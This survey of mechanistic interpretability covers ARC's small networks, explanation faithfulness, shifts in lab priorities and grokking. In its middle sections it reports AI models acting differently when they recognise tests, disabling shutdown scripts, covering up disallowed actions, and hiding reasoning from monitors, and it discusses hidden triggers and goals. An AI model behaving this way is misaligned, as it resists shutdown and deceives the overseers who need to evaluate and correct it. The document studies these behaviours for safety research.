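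They confirmed the method on 604 more networks with inputs of different lengths, and others have extended it to harder tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* applies it to the MLP layers of networks that do modular addition, and Wu and colleagues' proofs extend it to networks that combine shuffles. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the approach rewards both accuracy and simplicity, whereas a faithfulness score measures only accuracy.

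### AlgZoo: networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, asks for an estimate instead of a proof. A good explanation should let someone estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks.

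ARC has spent most of its effort on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | How far ARC has explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

The smallest network has two neurons. In an ideal version that ARC built by hand, one neuron ends up with the second number minus the first, and the other with the first minus the second. ReLU turns whichever is negative into zero, so the active neuron shows which number is smaller. The trained network does almost the same, but some of its weights don't quite balance. From the size of this imbalance, ARC estimated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by testing random inputs would take tens of thousands of trials.

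ARC also counts how many facts about the weights an explanation assumes. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative, for example, counts as one bit. The explanation of the smallest network uses about 40 bits, which is plausibly as much information as training needed to select those weights. ARC therefore considers the network fully understood.

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons compute. One holds the largest number so far, ignoring the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one earlier number left out, which gives the second-largest number when the one left out is the largest. Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to this design, and most of the 11 neurons it hadn't worked out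 have many more connections. ARC said that estimating the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does would be a major breakthrough.

This is consistent with the success with modular addition, where the networks were larger but their weights followed regular waves. The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. ARC's standard is also stricter, since it requires an explanation to account for errors as well as correct answers.

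### Scores that depend on the test

Zhang and colleagues found, using the circuit for Mary and John, that a faithfulness score depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already warned of this.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to reduce this dependence by covering a whole range of conditions. They join a network and its circuit into one larger network, then use a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input in the range. The method can also cover a range of values substituted for the removed parts. In image-recognition networks, their circuits came with these guarantees, whereas circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the full network after extremely small changes.

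In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied similar methods to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models. They first replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The overlap, where 1 means identical sets, fell to 0.27 in the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, but only to 0.62 in Gemma 2 2B.

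They then calculated guaranteed limits on how far an autoencoder's output could be from the model's real activations under such changes. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder for this purpose lowered the limit by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee stability for only two or three of the top 20 features. Much of this instability may come from the model itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word replacements.

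### Many perfect explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The study also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them under every swap. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

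Across many such networks, none had exactly one interpretation of this kind. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. However, XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs on which an explanation could fail. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although going beyond four gates made little further difference. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

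Choosing the smallest circuit helps less than one might expect. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines six parts by XOR:

output = x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) ⊕ 0

Identical terms cancel, so the output is x2. A search that deletes one part at a time removes the zero and then gets stuck, because deleting any one of the other five parts changes the output. But the first part alone gives the right answer. The second and fourth together also give it, and both parts of that pair are needed. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

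### Alignment maps that do the computing

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations leading to each possible output. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's answer after a swap, and output activations that produce that answer, so the map does the computing that the explanation attributes to the network.

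Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. Their task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and their algorithm checked the order in which the names appear. When the map was an eight-layer network, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though they couldn't do the task.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had similarly argued that almost any physical system can count as running a given program if people may label its states however they like. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) returns to this problem and considers whether to restrict the allowed maps. It notes that an account of explanation based on interventions can't by itself justify a restriction.

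### Ways to narrow the choice

One option is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, which had 410 million weights, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that they mostly detect structure the model has learned, though they sometimes scored higher than the model itself. A linear map can still isolate a circle or a curve if researchers swap all the directions the shape occupies. But Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction only when there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly, and they know of no principled way to choose among more complicated maps.

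Researchers could also accept several explanations at once. The clock and pizza algorithms are compatible at one level of description, and someone who only wants to control a model may not care which of two equally useful accounts is correct. Accepting several explanations doesn't resolve the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level that conflict over which gates the network uses or where they are.

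A more demanding test is prediction on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low, although the same maps worked on new sentences with familiar names. New inputs can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples, but only if they differ from those examples in a way that matters to the hypothesis.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents could predict the effects of prompt edits on unexpected behaviour in language models. An automated system found cases of such behaviour and edited the prompts to see what caused it. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the conversation.

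## Whether full reverse-engineering is a workable goal

Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to explain language models completely, and both have since changed their priorities. Their experience is useful evidence about whether this goal is workable, because they wanted to achieve it and had developed many of the methods.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, eight Google DeepMind researchers published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why their team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. They include Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, who led the studies of modular addition, ACDC and the shuffling networks respectively. They wrote that they were disappointed with progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including their own.

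Several obstacles still seemed far from a solution. Dictionaries of learned features leave errors that show no sign of going away. A larger sparse autoencoder captures concepts that a smaller one left in its error, so the error isn't just noise from overlapping features. Backup components make the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models also now work as agents that call tools over many turns, which involves far more computation than predicting one token. The team's impression was that networks have some readable structure that explains the main aspects of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Nearly all the field's successes had come from studying the readable structure.

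The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a measurable proxy task to stand in for it. For example, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another tries to discover it. The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

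Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how useful a small improvement in imperfect reconstruction was. The researchers say they learned much more once they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks.

One task was to classify inputs with probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features are easier to interpret, but they mostly did not hold up better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team had expected them to, because an ordinary probe can use every number in a layer and so can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from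 a model. They seemed to help detect personal information, but were outperformed on English-only data.

A second comparison came from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey computed a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations:

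steered activation = original activation − strength × steering vector

The rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this vector, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have predicted that the features would make such steering easier. The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. The team acknowledges this possibility but doubts it.

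Autoencoders and transcoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. They helped uncover features for familiar names, planned rhymes and a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The team concluded that these tools are good for discovery, but that someone looking for a specific concept should collect examples of it instead. In March 2025, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority.

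These results count against the hope that autoencoders would provide a complete list of a model's parts. They are weaker evidence against full reverse-engineering by other methods, such as splitting the weights. A probe can also score higher on a classification task without explaining anything, so its higher score doesn't show that a competing explanation is wrong.

### Anthropic's change a year later

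Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

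Lindsey's reasons include new safety problems. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were representing when they acted. Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These are reasons to want results soon, but they don't imply that a complete explanation is impossible.

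The Jacobian lens is an example of a less detailed level of description. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to list the concepts a model is poised to put into words at any point in its processing. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when one slightly changes each number in an earlier vector:

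entry (i, j) = change in later number i ÷ small change in earlier number j

The table differs between contexts, so the researchers average it over many token positions to get one fixed linear map for each layer. Suppose a small change in one direction shifts a later "Texas" signal by three times its own size in one context and by its own size in another. The averaged map would use a factor of two for both.

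Averaging makes the lens simple to apply, but some positions contribute very noisy values. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reduced this noise by sorting each layer's activations into clusters and computing a separate Jacobian for each cluster. They combined the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings.

Using the original lens, Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that models keep a small set of representations available for reporting and flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The lens can reveal reasoning that never appears in a model's output, but by design it reveals little about the automatic processing, which a complete account would also have to explain.

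### Whether a large network has a short description

People who doubt that full reverse-engineering is workable often combine three claims: that it is impossible, that it will take too long, and that other work is more useful now. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept the third without the first two. Google DeepMind's researchers hold roughly this position. They describe full reverse-engineering as far out of reach, but say they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

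The main argument that full reverse-engineering is impossible is about compression. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field rests on a flawed assumption, because a very large network may have no description short enough for a person to understand.

A counting argument gives this objection some initial support. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions that are more than k bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Almost every possible setting of a network's weights is incompressible in this sense.

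However, training doesn't pick weights at random, and an explanation doesn't have to reproduce every weight exactly. In the modular addition network, for instance, waves at just five frequencies reproduced the output weights almost perfectly. We can't infer from the counting argument how much of a language model is regular in this way.

Some of what a network learns surely can't be reduced to a short description. Nobody can work out the capital of Texas from the capital of France, so a full description of a model that knows a million unrelated facts has to include them all. An encyclopedia is also long and hard to compress, but people can use it because they can understand one article without reading the others. A network with a long description could be understandable in the same way if its parts can be studied separately.

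The evidence on whether networks can be fully reverse-engineered is mixed. Cammarata's case for legible neurons suggests that many of a network's parts can be understood. But the neurons that do arithmetic in language models implement many overlapping rules of thumb, and interference creates misleading connections between features. Work on compact proofs also suggests that some facts about even tiny networks have no short explanation.

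Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the goal in principle. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. Their argument doesn't guarantee that the explanation is short or unique, and Méloux and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it is unique. Nobody has yet shown that full reverse-engineering is impossible, or that it is possible for a large language model.

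### Whether it will take too long

Whether the work is too slow depends on the deadline. Google DeepMind's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and especially values results within two to five, in case advanced AI arrives that soon. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was optimistic in April 2025 about achieving an "MRI for AI" in five to ten years. It's too early to judge that forecast, which runs to between 2030 and 2035, and an MRI for AI could fall well short of a complete explanation.

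Progress so far seems slow. By early 2026, ARC considered its 10-weight network fully understood but had only partly explained its 432-weight network. Commercial models are many millions of times larger. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, but a language model also does many tasks at once, and researchers have only partly explained most of the individual tasks they have studied.

Defenders of the full goal can reply that this record mostly reflects how fast people work. People have explained some small networks almost completely, mostly by hand, and AI agents now do some of that work. Claude Opus 5.5 found copying heads from weights alone, and agents helped re-examine the supposed superposition in InceptionV1. Google DeepMind's researchers themselves list investigations by agents among the field's successes. If human labour was the main limit, a forecast based on progress up to 2025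 could be far too pessimistic.

Faster analysis helps most when there is a reliable way to check the results. An agent can propose explanations for millions of neurons, but someone still has to find out which are right and whether they combine into a correct account of the whole model. The agents in the 2026 circuit benchmark were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. Newer models may be better at both, and the tests could also improve. For now, there is stronger evidence that full reverse-engineering is too slow at the pace people were working than that it would be too slow with AI doing most of the analysis.

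The idea that networks are easier to read than researchers had thought has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That interest may bring the approach money, but it is not evidence of whether the approach will succeed.

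### Whether other work is more useful now

The claim that other work is more useful than full reverse-engineering has the most direct evidence. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment helped repair a safety test, even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model.

Google DeepMind's team similarly explained a behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Pro without looking at its activations. In one test, a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and is told that it will be shut down when it requests the next problem. It can disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it does. The team read Gemini's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. This explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some Codex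 models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Reading the model's reasoning was enough in this case because Gemini had written down the relevant conflict. If models do more of their reasoning internally, as Lindsey fears, methods that rely on written reasoning will miss more. That strengthens the case for studying activations, but a tool like the Jacobian lens might be enough without full reverse-engineering.

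The strongest argument for a complete account is that a partial one can miss hidden behaviour. Researchers can show that a model is able to deceive its users by finding one mechanism that does so, but to show that it never will, they have to rule out every such mechanism, including ones active only in rare situations. Suppose a nine-token phrase triggers harmful behaviour in a model with GPT-2 small's vocabulary. Testing a billion random nine-token inputs every second for a year would cover fewer than one in 10^25 of the possibilities. An explanation of 99% of the model's activity could also leave out the trigger. As testingthewaters recalls, part of the original hope for reverse-engineering was to anticipate problems that nobody had seen yet.

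Partial methods can still find some hidden behaviour, as in the hidden-goal exercise. But Google DeepMind's team notes that the researchers in that exercise had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions were essentially sophisticated text searches. It's very unclear whether those solutions would work on a goal that a model had developed by itself.

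A full explanation would be more reassuring, but researchers may not be able to get one. According to Wiblin, who interviewed the DeepMind researcher Nanda, Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Researchers could instead leave the messy part of a network unexplained and prove a limit on what it can do, which would give some of the same assurance with less work. But the limits they can prove are often much too loose, even for tiny networks.

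Critics of DeepMind's approach also worry about its effect on research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, only work that scores well survives, whether or not it improves understanding. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements.

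Google DeepMind's researchers accept part of this criticism. They think some of the field should continue with curiosity-driven science, but they disagree among themselves about how much. Their recommendation is about what the next researcher should do, on the assumption that such science already attracts more people than its value justifies. They find it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering in particular attracts too many.

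## Grokking: gradual change inside, sudden success outside

Once researchers know how a trained network does its task, they can look for the same mechanism in checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to see when it formed. They have done this most thoroughly for grokking, a network's delayed success on unseen examples.

### A network left training too long

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the OpenAI team found it by accident after leaving a small network training much longer than usual.

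They trained two-layer Transformers with about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings, to fill in arithmetic tables. In the best-known run, the task was division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations it appeared in. They trained the network on a random half of the 9,312 equations and tested it on the rest.

Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose above chance for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get close to perfect. The published curve has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise look more abrupt than it was. Test loss increased between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell.

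The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On the task of combining shuffles of five cards, when the model trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing a percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most of the other changes the team tried. But the best-known run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with several later explanations.

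### The addition circuit in earlier checkpoints

Nanda and colleagues knew that their finished network added numbers modulo 113 using waves at five key frequencies. They used this to define two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves for a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if the addition circuit can do the task by itself.
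- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It is low if the network can answer from memory, because memorised answers follow no regular wave and removing five frequencies hardly affects them.

The network trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with one step per epoch. The measures divided the part of the run that matters into three phases:

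| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network came to rely on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised, while its training and test losses hardly changed. The circuit was in place before test performance improved. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removed the memorised answers.

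During cleanup, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply and the weights quickly became concentrated on a few frequencies. "Gradual change inside" therefore describes the growth of the circuit better than the removal of the memorised answers.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases, partly overlapping, in a network that combines shuffles. Their measures tracked the directions that the finished network used, so the result doesn't depend on their disputed account of what the neurons compute. But Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when a network would grok.

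### Why accuracy jumps

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit. Suppose that, on an unseen pair, the addition circuit adds g to the logit of the right answer, and leftovers from memorisation add m to the logit of a wrong one. The network is right only if g is greater than m. Suppose also that over 10,000 epochs g rises steadily from 0 to 10 while m falls steadily from 10 to 0, with m higher or lower by up to 0.5 depending on the pair. Every pair then switches from wrong to right between epochs 4,750 and 5,250. Accuracy goes from 0% to 100% in a twentieth of the run, even though g and m change at a constant rate throughout.

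This can't be the whole explanation, because the test loss also dropped suddenly. In the example, the loss is roughly m − g while the wrong answer leads, so it would fall steadily from the start. The faster changes during cleanup must also contribute. Nanda and colleagues suggest that training removes the memorised answers faster as the circuit nears completion, because keeping them then increases the weight decay penalty by more than it reduces the training loss.

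### Why training replaces a solution that already works

A network with perfect training accuracy still has a loss above zero, so training continues to change its weights. Researchers have proposed several reasons why those changes eventually lead to a general solution:

| Explanation | Cause of the delay | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Weight decay slowly replaces memorised answers with a general circuit that needs smaller weights | A network loses the general solution if its training set becomes small enough |
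| Starting weight norm | The weights start too large, and shrinking them takes time | Large starting weights cause grokking on ordinary tasks too |
| Learned features | The network first fits the data with nearly fixed features, then learns better ones | Grokking can happen without weight decay |
| Softmax rounding | Rounding errors stop learning before the network generalises | Fixing the rounding allows grokking without weight decay |

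Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed the circuit-efficiency explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one, training can shift weight from the memorising circuit to the general one, keeping the logits on the training examples the same while reducing the penalty from weight decay. Generalisation is delayed if the general circuit also takes longer to learn.

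They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one general and one memorised, and let training set the strength of each. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, the test loss fell immediately.

Memorising more examples takes more weight, whereas an addition circuit handles new pairs without changing. There should therefore be a critical training-set size below which memorisation is more efficient. Varma and colleagues derived predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113:

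1. Networks that could only memorise, because their training answers were random, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits as the training set grew. Networks that used the addition circuit did not.
2. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to near zero. They called this ungrokking. The strength of weight decay didn't affect the size at which it happened, as the theory predicts.
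3. Near the critical size, the two solutions might end up balanced. In at least 6 of 200 runs, the network improved late in training but ended with only partial success, which they called semi-grokking. One such run reached 83%. The theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it.

The explanation correctly predicted behaviour that nobody had seen before, which few explanations of neural networks have done. This is strong evidence that efficiency matters when there is weight decay. However, the idea of a single critical dataset size is too simple. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% accuracy, while networks that had already grokked stayed at that level with only 800 to 1,000 pairs.

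The theory also depends on weight decay, which the best-known run by Power and colleagues lacked. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself slightly favours efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is slower and harder to produce. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, Nanda and colleagues' network did not grok. Its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never began to form.

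### Large weights, fixed features and rounding errors

*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to the size of the weights. Many settings with large weights fit the training data, but test performance is good only when the overall size of the weights, called their norm, is within a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples quickly, but its weights can take a long time to shrink into that range. The paper also reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker than on arithmetic and needed an unusual set-up.

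Explanations based on learned features don't require the weights to shrink. Early in training, a network may hardly change the features its random starting weights provide, and only learn how to combine them. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues (2024) produced grokking this way with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. On their account, a network whose starting features already suit the task should generalise early. The delay should also occur only with a moderate amount of data, enough for the network to learn good features but little enough that it can fit the examples without them.

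Leon also describes work by Xu and colleagues (2023) on networks whose training data included some deliberately wrong labels. The networks eventually classified new examples almost perfectly while still reproducing the wrong labels they had memorised. Generalisation therefore doesn't always require a cleanup phase.

Rounding can explain why many networks without weight decay get stuck. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If a wrong answer's logit is 17 below the right one, its exponential is about 0.00000004 times as large, too small to change the sum in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Once every wrong answer is rounded away like this, the right answer gets a probability of exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the example stops contributing to learning.

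*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that replacing softmax with a gentler function, StableMax, led to grokking on the common tasks without weight decay or any similar constraint, so a falling weight norm isn't necessary. Weight decay could help both by keeping logits from growing too large and by favoring efficient solutions, so this result doesn't rule out the efficiency theory.

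### Three stages in a network without attention

He and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between weight decay and reducing the training loss. They trained their 512-neuron network on addition modulo 23, using three quarters of the pairs and a weight decay of 2.

In the first stage, reducing the loss is the main influence on the weights, which grow quickly. The frequencies in each neuron all grow, but at different speeds, as they do when the network trains on every pair. The network memorises using a noisy version of the wave solution. It first learns pairs that appear in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, and gets the others wrong until it has learned these.

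By the end of this stage, the network correctly answers test pairs whose mirror image was in the training data, because it treats both orders alike. These should make up about 70% of the test pairs. Only the remaining 30% or so can show delayed generalisation, so overall accuracy jumps less than in the original experiment.

In the second stage, the strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The test loss drops sharply even though the total weight norm is still rising. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

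The wave that eventually dominates a neuron is already growing during memorisation, so this doesn't look like one circuit replacing another. Nanda and colleagues, however, found that their network wasn't yet using its key frequencies at that point. The difference may come from the amount of training data or the lack of attention layers. Because the networks differ, we can't assume that every network that groks goes through the same three phases.

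### How reliably networks grok

Studies published in 2026 have trained many networks from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained 960 small Transformers on modular arithmetic. In one comparison, only 8 of 25 one-layer networks trained with a weight decay of 1 exceeded 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs. When the researchers rescaled every residual stream vector to length 1, made several changes to the embeddings and the output, and removed weight decay, all 25 networks passed that threshold, after an average of 768 epochs.

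The faster set-up was less reliable in other tests, succeeding in 1 of 10 runs on subtraction modulo 113 and none of 10 on addition modulo 59. Success also wasn't always permanent. All 25 ordinary two-layer networks passed 95%, but 22 later fell to 95% or below at least once. At the end of training, 23 were above 95%.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared architectures on addition modulo 97, training on a fifth of the pairs. After fitting the training pairs, Transformers took an average of 50,800 more steps to succeed on the test pairs, and MLPs took 45,600. Grokking therefore also happens outside Transformers, but the study used different optimisers for the two architectures, so the similar delays don't show that architecture has no effect.

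Manir and Rupa also report that four-layer MLPs failed in all five runs, and conclude that deeper networks need extra stabilisation. Their other results cast doubt on that conclusion. Four-layer MLPs with the same activation function succeeded in all five runs when they were twice as wide and had less weight decay and a higher learning rate. All three changes were made at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

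*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied a Transformer with 11,856 weights. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that grokked rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to zero. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and therefore the rounding, changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Some seeds that had failed now grokked and others that had grokked now failed, with no detectable change in the overall rate. Three apparent discoveries from single runs, including one that graphics processors suppress grokking, disappeared when Ootani tested more seeds. However, test accuracy lagged only briefly behind training accuracy in these networks, so they barely show the long delay that made grokking famous.

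The delay can disappear because a network generalises immediately or because it never generalises. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised without a delay, while those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds that in MLPs the time to grok is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the share of data used for training, so 41% more data halves it. Doubling the network's width cuts it only by a factor of 1.2. The rule for data probably breaks down near the minimum amount needed to grok. It predicts that going from 30% to 29% of the data would add about 7% to the time, far less than the 40% to 50% that Power and colleagues measured on shuffles.

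### Whether grokking is a true phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a point where some property of a very large system stops varying smoothly as conditions change. A steep curve from one small network isn't enough to show this.

The clearest thresholds concern the amount of data. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024), the networks that Power and colleagues trained eventually generalise perfectly only if the share of the data used for training is above a critical value, and grokking is most pronounced near that value. The paper finds a similar threshold in a much simpler classifier, set by the ratio of input dimensions to training examples. But these thresholds concern how different runs would end if training continued indefinitely, so they don't make the jump during one run a phase transition. Even the threshold in dataset size may not be sharp,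 since Varma and colleagues found that accuracy after ungrokking varied smoothly with the amount of data.

Theories that treat the network as a physical system differ on whether grokking is an abrupt transition of the same class as boiling. Leon summarises work by Rubin and colleagues (2024), who found such a transition in two-layer networks that train with added noise until they settle. Some neurons switch from general-purpose weights to weights suited to the task. Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how many weight settings go with each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found no barrier between memorising and generalising, which they consider incompatible with a transition of that class. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) favours Zhang and colleagues' comparison with glass, which relaxes slowly towards a more stable state. The Rubin and Zhang results come from different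 kinds of training, so both could be right.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) makes the claim most directly. Wang feeds a network's gradients into a simulation modelled on earthquakes, in which large values spill over to their neighbours, and measures how the largest cascade grows with network size. The exponent of this growth rises from about 0.90 to 1.20 around the time the network learns its task. Random gradients give an exponent of 1.

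That exponent rises continuously, so the measurement doesn't show a discontinuity. The network is also trained and tested on the same four XOR examples, so it can't fit its training data first and generalise later. Wang cites a companion study that finds the same pattern in modular addition. For networks trained in the usual way, the evidence so far fits a steep but continuous change. A strict phase transition would have to become sharper as the networks grow.

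### What carries over to language models

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,830 or so pairs about 10,000 times before it generalised. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, and their training loss stays well above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. They therefore rarely spend long with their training data fully fitted.

When training examples are not repeated, small networks still learn suddenly, but they don't grok. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on newly generated sums of five-digit numbers, and its training and test losses fell together in several sharp drops as it learned to produce different digits of the answer. When trained on only 700 sums, it grokked. Similarly, a two-layer attention-only model trained to continue repeated sequences formed induction heads suddenly when given fresh sequences, with no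 gap between training and test loss, but grokked when given only 512. A sudden improvement in a language model is therefore not evidence of grokking by itself.

Weight decay is also weaker in language models. Nanda and colleagues' settings shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. A learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, common values for language models, shrink weights by only 0.003% per step. Varma and colleagues also say their explanation requires two groups of circuits, one that memorises quickly and one that generalises slowly, with nothing in between. But they expect language models to have many circuits with widely varying speeds and efficiencies.

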